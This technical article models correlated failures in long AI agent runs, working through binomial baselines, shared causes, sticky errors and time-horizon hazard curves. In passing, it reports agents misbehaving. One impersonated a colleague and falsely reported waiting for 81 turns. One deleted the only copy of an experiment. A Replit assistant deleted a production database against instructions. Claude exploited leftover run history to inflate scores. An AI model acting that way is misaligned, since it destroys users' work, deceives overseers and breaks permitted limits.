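# Detecting Correlated Failures in Long AI Agent Runs from Extreme Outcomes

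## The independent-step model and what an extreme run can say about it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing an action, such as running a command or sending a message, and reading the result before choosing again. A long task can take hundreds of these steps. The simplest way to predict how often an agent will fail is to assume that every step has the same small chance of failing, whatever happened at the other steps. Under this assumption, called the independent-step model, runs in which many steps fail should almost never occur. When one does occur, it may be bad luck, or the model may be wrong because failures come in groups. Several other explanations fit a single run of this kind just as well.

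### Runs, steps and severity scores

A run, also called a trial, episode or trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at one task. A step is one decision or action by the agent, together with the environment's response. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, and divided each step into a thought, an action and an observation. The runs averaged 28 steps on the software tasks and 33 on the computer-use tasks, and the longest reached 200.

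A per-step failure rate depends on the rule for what counts as a failed step. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as failed only if the agent committed to something (merely reading a file does not count), the choice was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led the task away from any path to a solution. A sensible action that happened to end badly is not a failed step under this rule. A figure such as 1% therefore means little without the rule used to calculate it.

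A run may also be long because it went badly, whereas the independent-step model treats its length as fixed in advance. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

A severity score is a number that measures how bad a run was, such as failed steps, money lost or hours overrun. The choice of score can decide which runs look extreme. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. This run is terrible when scored by wasted turns but mild when scored by changes to outside systems, since the agent only renamed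 an account and misdirected a message.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight each violation of a safety constraint at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and score an attempt by its worst violation. Scores are capped at 1, so beyond a certain level of harm, a worse outcome scores no higher. Measures in money or hours have no such cap, so they are better suited to studying extremes but also more sensitive to a single disaster. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. One measure that keeps the bad cases in view is conditional value-at-risk, the average result within a chosen worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 5%. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) sets out to estimate this measure.

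### The model and a 200-step example

Suppose that a task takes N steps, that each step goes right with probability p, and that the run succeeds only if all N steps go right. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is $p^N$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes this as $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, where $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the per-step failure rate. This is never more than $e^{-\varepsilon N}$, so the chance of success falls exponentially as the task gets longer. At p = 0.99, as Wang and colleagues note, the chance of a perfect run drops below one half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that once steps are already reliable, a small gain in step accuracy allows much longer tasks. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps at which the chance of success drops below one half from 69 to 693.

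Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes the model through the hazard, which is the probability of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. For any process, the chance of getting through N steps without a failure is the product

$$(1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_N),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the hazard at step t. The independent-step model sets all these hazards equal. An agent that has come through 150 steps cleanly is then exactly as likely to fail at the next one as it was at the first. Ord remarks that such memorylessness would be surprising in a reasoning agent.

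People who use the formula mostly treat it as a baseline. Ord claims only that it roughly holds for one set of tasks, and suggests measuring departures from it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* goes on to report experiments in which step accuracy does not stay constant. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is the assumption that researchers try to reject with a test.

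Now take an agent whose task needs 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of failing independently of the rest. The average run contains two failed steps. The number of failed steps, K, follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{200}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{200-k}.$$

| Failed steps in the run | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 27.2% |
| 3 | 18.1% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 5 to 9 | 5.2% |
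| 10 or more | 0.004% |

Under the independent-step model, about 4 runs in 100,000 should have ten or more failures. Seeing such a run among the first hundred is therefore good reason to doubt the model, but an operator with 100,000 recorded runs should expect a few.

We can judge this agent in two ways. If any failed step ruins the run, only the top row of the table matters, and the agent succeeds 13.4% of the time. If users can tolerate a few failed steps but fear a run in which everything goes wrong, the bottom row matters. Dependence affects these two measures differently. With the average held at two failed steps, concentrating the failures in fewer runs leaves more runs clean and makes the worst ones worse. An agent can therefore have a success rate above $p^N$ and still produce disasters that would be nearly impossible under the independent-step model. Chen and colleagues point to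 a similar split in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered.

### Dependence between steps, runs and agents

The independent-step model concerns the steps inside one run. The 81 turns spent waiting for Alex Turner are clearly not independent, since they all rest on one false belief.

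Separate runs can also fail together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability. Shared conditions can also inflate an agent's scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier runs. Dependent runs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks in simulated web services, with five runs per task. Each model's 55 runs on the longest tasks came from only eleven simulated worlds, and treating those runs as independent would have made the uncertainty look about half as large as it was.

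Dependence between agents matters most where one agent checks another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives a wrong answer. Suppose a worker errs in 1% of cases and a checker misses 1% of errors. If their failures are independent, an error gets through in one case in 10,000. If the checker shares the worker's weaknesses and misses every error it makes, the rate rises to one in 100.

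### Six readings of a very bad run

Suppose the 200-step agent produces a run with ten failed steps, or a loss that looked just as improbable. This may be bad luck, because a single event with a probability of 1 in 25,000 can happen even when the model is entirely correct.

The errors may be sticky, meaning that a wrong step makes the next steps more likely to be wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. At that ratio, a single error can lead to a long stretch of failures.

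Failures may have a shared cause, a single condition such as a false belief or a broken tool that raises the failure rate of many steps, runs or agents at once. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one in the company's coding agent. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, and the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug affected many steps within a session, and it affected the sessions of unrelated users. It was hard to reproduce and appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Two other product changes,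 one released before the bug and one after, also made the agent worse, and together the three looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Sticky errors and shared causes can leave similar records, but they need different fixes. Catching the first slip early stops a sticky sequence but doesn't fix a bug that keeps deleting the agent's reasoning.

Task heterogeneity (differences in difficulty between tasks) can look like dependence between steps when an analyst pools the runs. If nine tasks in ten have a per-step failure rate of 0.5% and the tenth has a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is still 1%. But a 200-step run on a hard task averages eleven failed steps, so a run with ten is not unusual, even though the steps are independent within every task. Ord raises the same problem for success rates. If each task has its own constant hazard, the hazard in the pooled data will appear to fall over time.

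A single failed step can cause an enormous loss, even if failures are not grouped. In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved. Rabanser and colleagues mention a better-known case, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

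Finally, the fault may lie in the grader or the logging. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test on which the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed several such problems and ran the model in less restrictive software. In one part of a public collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 runs had ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and 21 of those 25 are labeled as the fault of an agent other than the one that crashed. The cause of a suspicious score is not always so clear. Wan and colleagues found 18 combinations of simulated world and task length, out of 226, that no model passed. The grader checked intermediate steps that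 the instructions did not mention, but a reference solution passed, and the researchers leave open whether the tasks were unfair or just too hard.

### Why the choice of reading matters

If the run was bad luck, the operator should change nothing, because a new prompt or an extra safeguard would address a fault that does not exist. If the grading was wrong, the operator should improve the grader. If a single step was ruinous, the operator should limit the damage one step can do, and should revise the estimate of losses even if the count of failed steps was accurate.

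A misspecified model, one whose assumptions are wrong, is more serious because every risk estimate built on it is wrong too, including the 13.4% chance of a clean run, the money set aside for the worst case and the protection expected from a second agent. But the model can be wrong even if the steps are independent. If the true failure rate is 2% and the steps are independent, ten or more failures occur in about 1 run in 130, compared with 1 in 25,000 at the assumed rate. A run with ten failed steps can therefore be strong evidence against the assumed model without being evidence of dependence. To show that the steps are dependent, an investigator has to rule out a higher failure rate and a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Attributing the failures to a particular shared cause requires further evidence. Anthropic, for example, had to trace its coding agent's forgetfulness to a specific software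 change.

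## How dependence changes success rates and worst outcomes

Suppose the 200-step agent still fails at 1% of its steps on average, but its failures now tend to occur in the same runs. This clustering, called positive dependence, makes flawless runs more common and disastrous runs far more common. The increase in flawless runs is less obvious than the increase in disastrous runs, and at least one published derivation has the wrong sign for it.

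### Two steps and one coin

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. An agent takes two steps, and each goes right half the time. If the steps are independent, both go right in a quarter of runs. If a single coin flip decides both steps, so that both go right on heads and both go wrong on tails, each step still goes right half the time, but half of all runs are now flawless. Both steps also fail in half of all runs instead of a quarter, because their failures now occur in the same runs. Dependence can also reduce the share of flawless runs. If step 1 goes right only on heads and step 2 only on tails, no run is flawless.

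For two steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$, the formula is

$$P(\text{both right}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The chance that both steps fail is $\varepsilon^2 + \rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so the same amount is added at both ends. It comes out of the runs with exactly one failure.

### When the failure rate differs from run to run

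In a longer run, a shared cause can work much like the coin. Suppose that each run has its own failure rate Q, fixed before the first step, and that the steps are independent once Q is known. A tool that is broken in some runs and works in others would have this effect. The chance of a flawless run is then the average of $(1-Q)^N$ over all runs. Because the curve $(1-q)^N$ bends upward, its average over several rates is higher than its value at the average rate:

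$$E\big[(1-Q)^N\big] \ge (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. To see what happens to the other counts, divide the probability of k failed steps when the rate varies by its probability when the rate is always $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{P_{\text{varying}}(K=k)}{P_{\text{fixed}}(K=k)} = E\left[\left(\frac{Q}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-Q}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{N-k}\right].$$

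For any given value of Q, the expression in brackets is an exponential function of k, so its average over Q also bends upward as k grows. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the ratio cannot always be above 1 or always below it. Both also have the same average number of failures, so the ratio cannot cross 1 only once. Since it bends upward, it must start above 1, fall below it and then rise above it again. Dependence therefore makes flawless runs and very bad runs more likely, and runs with a moderate number of failures rarer.

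Mathematicians have long known results of this kind, and *Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures* (2009) unifies many of them. Credit analysts use the same model for loans that share an economic environment. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) points out that a change in how Q varies can alter the chances of both mild and severe outcomes without changing the average number of defaults.

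Suppose 95% of the 200-step agent's runs have a failure rate of 0.5% per step and the other 5% have a rate of 10.5%. The average rate is still 1% per step (0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5%), so runs still average two failed steps.

| Failed steps in the run | Every run at 1% | 95% of runs at 0.5%, 5% at 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 5.8% |
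| 4 | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 or more | 0.004% | 5.0% |

When failure rates differ between runs in this way, instead of being 1% for every run, the share of flawless runs rises from 13% to 35%. The share with ten or more failures rises more than a thousandfold, from 4 in 100,000 to about 5 in 100. An operator who watches 100 runs then has a 99% chance of seeing at least one run with ten or more failures, up from 0.4%. Runs with five to nine failures almost disappear, because runs in the large group rarely have that many and runs in the small group, which average 21 failures, rarely have so few.

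Dependence makes flawless runs more likely because the hazard, the chance that a run with no failures so far fails at the next step, falls as the run continues. It is 1% at the first step, about 0.7% after ten clean steps, and below 0.6% after twenty. By then, most runs with the high failure rate have already failed, so a clean record is evidence that a run has the low failure rate, not that the agent has improved during the run.

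Lin and colleagues turn this into a general formula that does not assume a separate rate for each run. For any one step, let a be the overall chance that it goes right, b the chance that it goes right after a clean record, and c the chance of a clean record up to that point. Then

$$b = a + \rho\,\sqrt{a(1-a)\cdot\frac{1-c}{c}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between having a clean record and getting the step right. If this correlation is never negative, multiplying the overall step rates gives too low a figure for success. The ratio $(1-c)/c$ grows as clean records become rare, so even a weak correlation can make a large difference in a long run.

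In most available measurements, long runs succeed more often than the product of their step success rates predicts. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that this product underestimated the success rate at every length beyond a few steps. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of chains of twenty subtasks, while its success rates on single subtasks predicted about 35%, although they also graded the chains more leniently.

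### How much the number of failures varies

The variance of the failure count measures how widely runs differ. For any set of steps, it is the sum of the variances of the single steps plus the covariances of all pairs. Each of the N steps has variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. There are N(N−1) ordered pairs of different steps, and each contributes $r\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, where r is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between the failures of two steps of the same run. This gives

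$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = N\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,[1+(N-1)r].$$

With r = 0, only the binomial variance remains. Any excess over it is called overdispersion.

When each run has its own failure rate, r equals the variance of Q divided by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. In the example, Q has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.10² = 0.000475, so r is 0.000475 / 0.0099, or about 0.05. The bracket in the formula comes to 10.5, and the variance of the number of failed steps rises from 2.0 to 20.9. The increase is large because each step is correlated with 199 others, and the small covariances add up. An analyst who compared steps two at a time might well dismiss a correlation of 0.05 as negligible.

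The formula doesn't show why runs differ. The figures would be the same if no tool had broken and 5% of the tasks were instead harder than the rest.

### Sticky errors and shared causes

Sticky errors also make the count more variable, but the effect depends differently on the length of the run. Let the failure rate be u after a right step and v after a wrong one, regardless of earlier steps, and let $\kappa = v - u$. The run is then a two-state Markov chain. *Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution* (Dekking and Kong, 2011) derives the exact variance and the probability of every possible count for such a chain.

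The difference from a shared cause lies in how long the correlation lasts. If $r_d$ is the correlation between two steps that are d steps apart, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = N\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\left[1+2\sum_{d=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{d}{N}\right)r_d\right].$$

Under a cause that affects the whole run, step 1 is as strongly correlated with step 200 as with step 2. Every $r_d$ equals r, and the bracket becomes 1 + (N−1)r, which grows with the length of the run. With sticky errors, $r_d = \kappa^d$, which shrinks quickly with distance. The sum then levels off, and for long runs the bracket approaches a constant:

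$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}.$$

*Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (Mizera, Pang and Yuan, 2015) uses an equivalent expression to calculate how long a simulation must run before its average reaches a chosen precision.

Rahman and colleagues measured that a wrong step was 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one. With a ratio of 12 and the average failure rate held at 1%, the failure rate is 0.9% after a right step and 10.8% after a wrong one. The difference $\kappa$ is about 0.10, and the variance rises by only 22%. The share of flawless runs rises from 13.4% to 16.4%, and the share of runs with ten or more failures rises from 4 in 100,000 to about 3 in 10,000. This eightfold increase is much smaller than the thousandfold increase in the two-group example. At these rates, about nine in ten wrong steps are followed by a right one, so long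 stretches of failure are rare. The same ratio would produce long stretches only in an agent that errs often to begin with. For example, if the failure rate were 5% after a right step, it would be 60% after a wrong one.

| Steps in the run | Variance multiplied by, with sticky errors (ratio of 12) | Variance multiplied by, with a run-level shared cause (r = 0.048) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
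| 200 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 97 |

An extreme count in a long run is stronger evidence of a run-level cause than of sticky errors, because short streaks average out over a long run, while a broken tool keeps causing failures until the run ends. Suppose 200 steps fail in a run of 2,000, where the average is 20. With the sticky errors just described, the standard deviation is about 5, so 200 failures is more than 35 standard deviations above the average. In the two-group example, one run in twenty belongs to the group that averages 210 failures, and 200 is an ordinary count for that group.

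Sticky errors could produce the tenfold increase in variance at 200 steps, but the stickiness would have to be extreme. The failure rate would need to be 83% after a wrong step and 0.17% after a right one, and a typical streak of errors would then last about six steps.

The shape of the distribution can also help distinguish stickiness from a shared cause. Dekking and Kong prove that the distribution of the failure count in a two-state chain has a single peak, leaving aside the two end points (no failures and all failures). The two-group example has a second peak, since about 1 run in 220 has exactly 21 failed steps but only about 1 in 33,000 has exactly eight. A clear second peak of this kind is therefore evidence against simple stickiness. Its absence doesn't rule out a shared cause, because a cause whose strength varies smoothly from run to run need not produce a second peak.

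The contrast holds only if the run is much longer than the streaks. The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner never recovered from its false belief, so the effect had no later turns over which to average out. If the wrong state usually lasts until the run ends, we can't use the failure count alone to distinguish stickiness from a cause that begins partway through.

### A derivation with the wrong sign

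Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, a study of ten open models on 396 tasks, argue that positive correlation makes success fall faster than independence predicts. In an appendix, they consider T steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$ and give every pair of failures a covariance of $\rho\varepsilon^2$. (Their $\rho$ is scaled differently from an ordinary correlation and can exceed 1.) They correctly derive the variance of the number of failures as $T\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + T(T-1)\rho\varepsilon^2$, which is the formula given above in other symbols. From this they conclude that

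$$P(\text{all succeed}) \le \exp\left(-\varepsilon T - \frac{\rho\varepsilon^2\,T(T-1)}{2}\right).$$

The two-step coin is a counterexample to this bound. It has T = 2, $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 and a covariance of 0.25, so $\rho$ = 1. The upper bound on the chance of success is $e^{-1.25}$, or 0.29, but the true chance is 0.5. The bound also fails at realistic rates. If two steps each fail 1% of the time, and always together, both succeed in 99% of runs. The bound allows at most 97.1%, which is lower than the 98.0% expected under independence.

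Khanal and colleagues subtract the term for pairs when they should add it. The chance that neither of two steps fails is 1 minus each step's chance of failure, plus the chance that both fail, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. This equals $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \rho\varepsilon^2$, which rises with $\rho$. A larger variance does not imply fewer flawless runs when the average is fixed, since part of the extra variance comes from having more runs with no failures.

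In their discussion, they go further and claim that a task's failure probability is at least on the order of $\varepsilon e^{\rho T}$, "exponentially worse than the independent case". This cannot hold in general, because the chance that at least one of T steps fails is at most $T\varepsilon$ under any dependence, and that bound grows only linearly with T. The 200-step agent already fails in 86.6% of runs when its steps are independent, so dependence could raise its failure rate by at most 13.4 percentage points.

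The intuition behind the argument is that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". This may be true, but it has no bearing on flawless runs. In the sticky model, the chance of a flawless run is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-u)^{N-1},$$

which does not contain v, the failure rate after a wrong step. By the time the agent is confused, the run has already lost its clean record. If stickiness comes on top of an unchanged u, the average number of failures rises and later steps go wrong more often, but an agent whose first step is right has the same chance of finishing cleanly as before. If the average is held fixed, u has to fall, and flawless runs become more common.

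Success falls faster than exponentially if the failure rate rises during a run, for instance because the agent handles long histories less well. Suppose steps fail independently, and the failure rate climbs steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the 200th. About 47% of runs complete the first 100 steps without a failure. If the second hundred were no harder, 22% would complete all 200, but only 13% do. Such a decline is therefore a sign that failure rates rise during a run or that longer tasks are harder at every step, not evidence of positive correlation.

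Confusion can produce such a rise if a wrong step damages the run without ending it. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or recovers with some fixed probability. A clean run cannot fail directly, so the hazard of failure starts at zero. Without recovery, the hazard climbs to nearly 3% by step 100 because a growing share of the surviving runs is contaminated. Only about 10% of runs survive that long, compared with about 60% when the recovery probability is 0.25. The parameters are only illustrative, but the model gives a correct version of the claim that confusion hurts long runs. In the model, the way to improve survival is to detect errors and recover from them.

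Khanal and colleagues also recommend that training prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate alone. If the average failure rate stayed the same, this would make an agent that must get every step right succeed less often. In the two-group example, removing the correlation would cut flawless runs from 35% to 13%. It would also nearly eliminate runs with ten or more failures, so the advice makes more sense where disasters are the main worry.

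### Chains, backups and the limits of pairwise correlations

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a general version of the result. A set of failures is "associated" if any two quantities that can only go up when more steps fail never have a negative covariance. Both the shared-cause model and the sticky model (with v above u) meet this condition. If step k fails with probability $p_k$, then association implies

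$$P(\text{any step fails}) \le 1-\prod_k(1-p_k), \qquad P(\text{all steps fail}) \ge \prod_k p_k.$$

The left-hand inequality applies to a chain, which fails if any step fails. Positive association makes a chain more likely to succeed. The right-hand inequality applies to a redundant system, such as a worker with backups, which fails only if every part fails. Positive association makes this kind of system more likely to fail.

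In Li's example, two steps each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298 between their failures. This is the average across Li's tests of language models that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Li traced it mainly to inputs that were hard at both stages. Compared with independent failures, this correlation lowers the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75% to 8.3%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, nearly sevenfold.

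Association is a stronger condition than positive correlation between every pair of steps, and the difference matters with as few as three steps. Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps fails half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08.

| Number of failed steps | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 27% |

At least one step fails in 73% of runs in case A and 96% in case B, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. So with the same positive pairwise correlations, a chain can fail less often or more often than it would with independent steps. The two cases also have the same variance, because the variance formula uses only the average rate and the pairwise correlations. Li shows that any value from 73% to 96%, but none outside that range, is possible with the same pairwise data.

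The same ambiguity affects the 200-step agent, even among models in which positive dependence always helps. When the average failure rate is 1% and the variance is about ten times the binomial figure, 35% of runs are flawless in the two-group example, about 62% if the failure rate follows a beta distribution across runs, and about 70% with the extreme sticky errors described earlier. An investigator who knows only the average and the intraclass correlation can tell that runs vary too much for the independent-step model, but not how often the agent succeeds.

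Pairwise data can still give an upper bound on the failure rate. Li's bound is the sum of the steps' individual failure rates minus the joint failure probability of each pair in a set that links all the steps without forming a loop. For the three steps above, this gives 1.5 − 0.27 − 0.27 = 0.96, which equals the failure rate in case B.

Joint failures are rare, however, so estimating how often they happen takes many runs. If two steps fail together in 1.67% of runs, an investigator needs about 180 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure at least once. A measured correlation may also come from the scoring rather than the agent. In all 20,958 samples checked from an earlier design of Li's experiment, the correct answer at the second stage was just another name for the correct answer at the first. The average correlation between the two stages was 0.78, and it fell to 0.30 once the second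 stage used a separate question.

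## Evidence from success rates on longer tasks

Counting how often two steps fail together takes many labelled runs, but researchers already have success rates for dozens of models on tasks of different lengths. The independent-step model predicts how these rates should fall as tasks get longer, so a different pattern is evidence against it. But success rates depend only on whether each run passed, so they are evidence about the chance of a clean run and not about how bad the worst runs are.

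### METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life

The most widely used data come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly technical tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, which is neither the time the agent takes nor the number of its steps. For each agent, METR fits the curve

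$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. The agent should succeed half the time on tasks of length h, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

Ord proposed a simpler one. Suppose that every minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure for the agent, so that the hazard is constant. Then

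$$S(t)=2^{-t/h},$$

and h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord's suggested mechanism is a long series of subtasks, all of which must go right.

The formula also gives the task length at which an agent has any other success rate p, $h \ln p/\ln 0.5$. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

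Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and found that they fit about as well overall as METR's own, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord compared the fits by eye, called the results "merely suggestive", and asked for a formal test. The tasks were also unusually tidy, in that a computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, and limits on resources were loose. Even on these tasks, people did better at long lengths than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate at twelve hours was above 20%.

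### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes, is

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where s is a time scale and $\kappa$ is a shape parameter. The hazard is proportional to $t^{\kappa-1}$. It is constant if $\kappa$ = 1, which gives Ord's model, and it falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1. At $\kappa$ = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

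Hamilton found a shape below 1, meaning a falling hazard, for every model. The shape was about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human value. Hamilton interpreted the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because every model's shape was significantly below 1.

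The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, the Weibull curve scored better for seven models and METR's for another seven. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry (2026) left out one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well each curve predicted the results on it. The Weibull curve and most versions of METR's did similarly well, and METR's curve with a single slope for all models predicted best.

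Curves that fit equally well can still differ at very high success rates. For example, if an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, we can choose the slope of METR's curve so that it matches the Weibull curve at 80% as well as at 50%.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
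| METR's curve, slope 0.73 | 18 minutes | 14 seconds | 27% |

Ord puts the disagreement at the 99% level much higher, with a Weibull horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton's text doesn't settle this, because it gives factors of both 10 and 100 at 99.9%, and one of those percentages must be a misprint. Hamilton also reports that the two curves roughly agree between 20% and 80%. If a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 meets METR's curve exactly at those two points, its horizon is about a quarter as long at 99% and a twelfth as long at 99.9%. For a factor of 20 at 99%, two curves with the same 50% horizon would already have to differ almost twofold at 80%. Barry's reported horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a factor of only about 2.4. Ord's figure may be right for particular fits, but it looks too high as a general rule.

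Nobody has the data to measure these horizons directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated results page, gives no 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Failures on easy tasks can also distort the rest of the fitted curve. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve became steeper.

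### How a mixture of tasks produces a falling hazard

The hazard may seem to fall only because the tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord warned. Frank Proschan demonstrated this effect in 1963 with records of air-conditioning failures on a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. In the pooled records, the hazard appeared to fall as the time since the last failure grew. Within single aircraft, the records were consistent with a constant hazard, but the rate differed between aircraft. Proschan proved that pooling different constant hazards always produces a falling one, because the units with high rates drop out first.

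To see how large the effect can be, suppose that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks and thirty minutes on the other half.

| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 77% | 2% | 39% | 13% |
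| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The last column shows the hourly failure rate implied by comparing the overall success rate at each task length with the rate for tasks one hour shorter. This implied rate falls from 42% to 8%, even though the true hourly chance of failure stays at 8% on easier tasks and 75% on harder ones. The fall can therefore occur even when the steps within each task are completely independent.

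Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if task difficulty varies in the same way at every length, a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ can come from tasks whose own shape is $\kappa$ or any higher value. A measured shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, Zhao fitted a Weibull curve to the pooled results and obtained a shape of 0.53, slightly below most of the values that Hamilton found for leading models. METR's curve allows the same range of explanations whenever its slope is 1 or less, which means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

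METR's tasks do differ this much. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. According to Zhao, they found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

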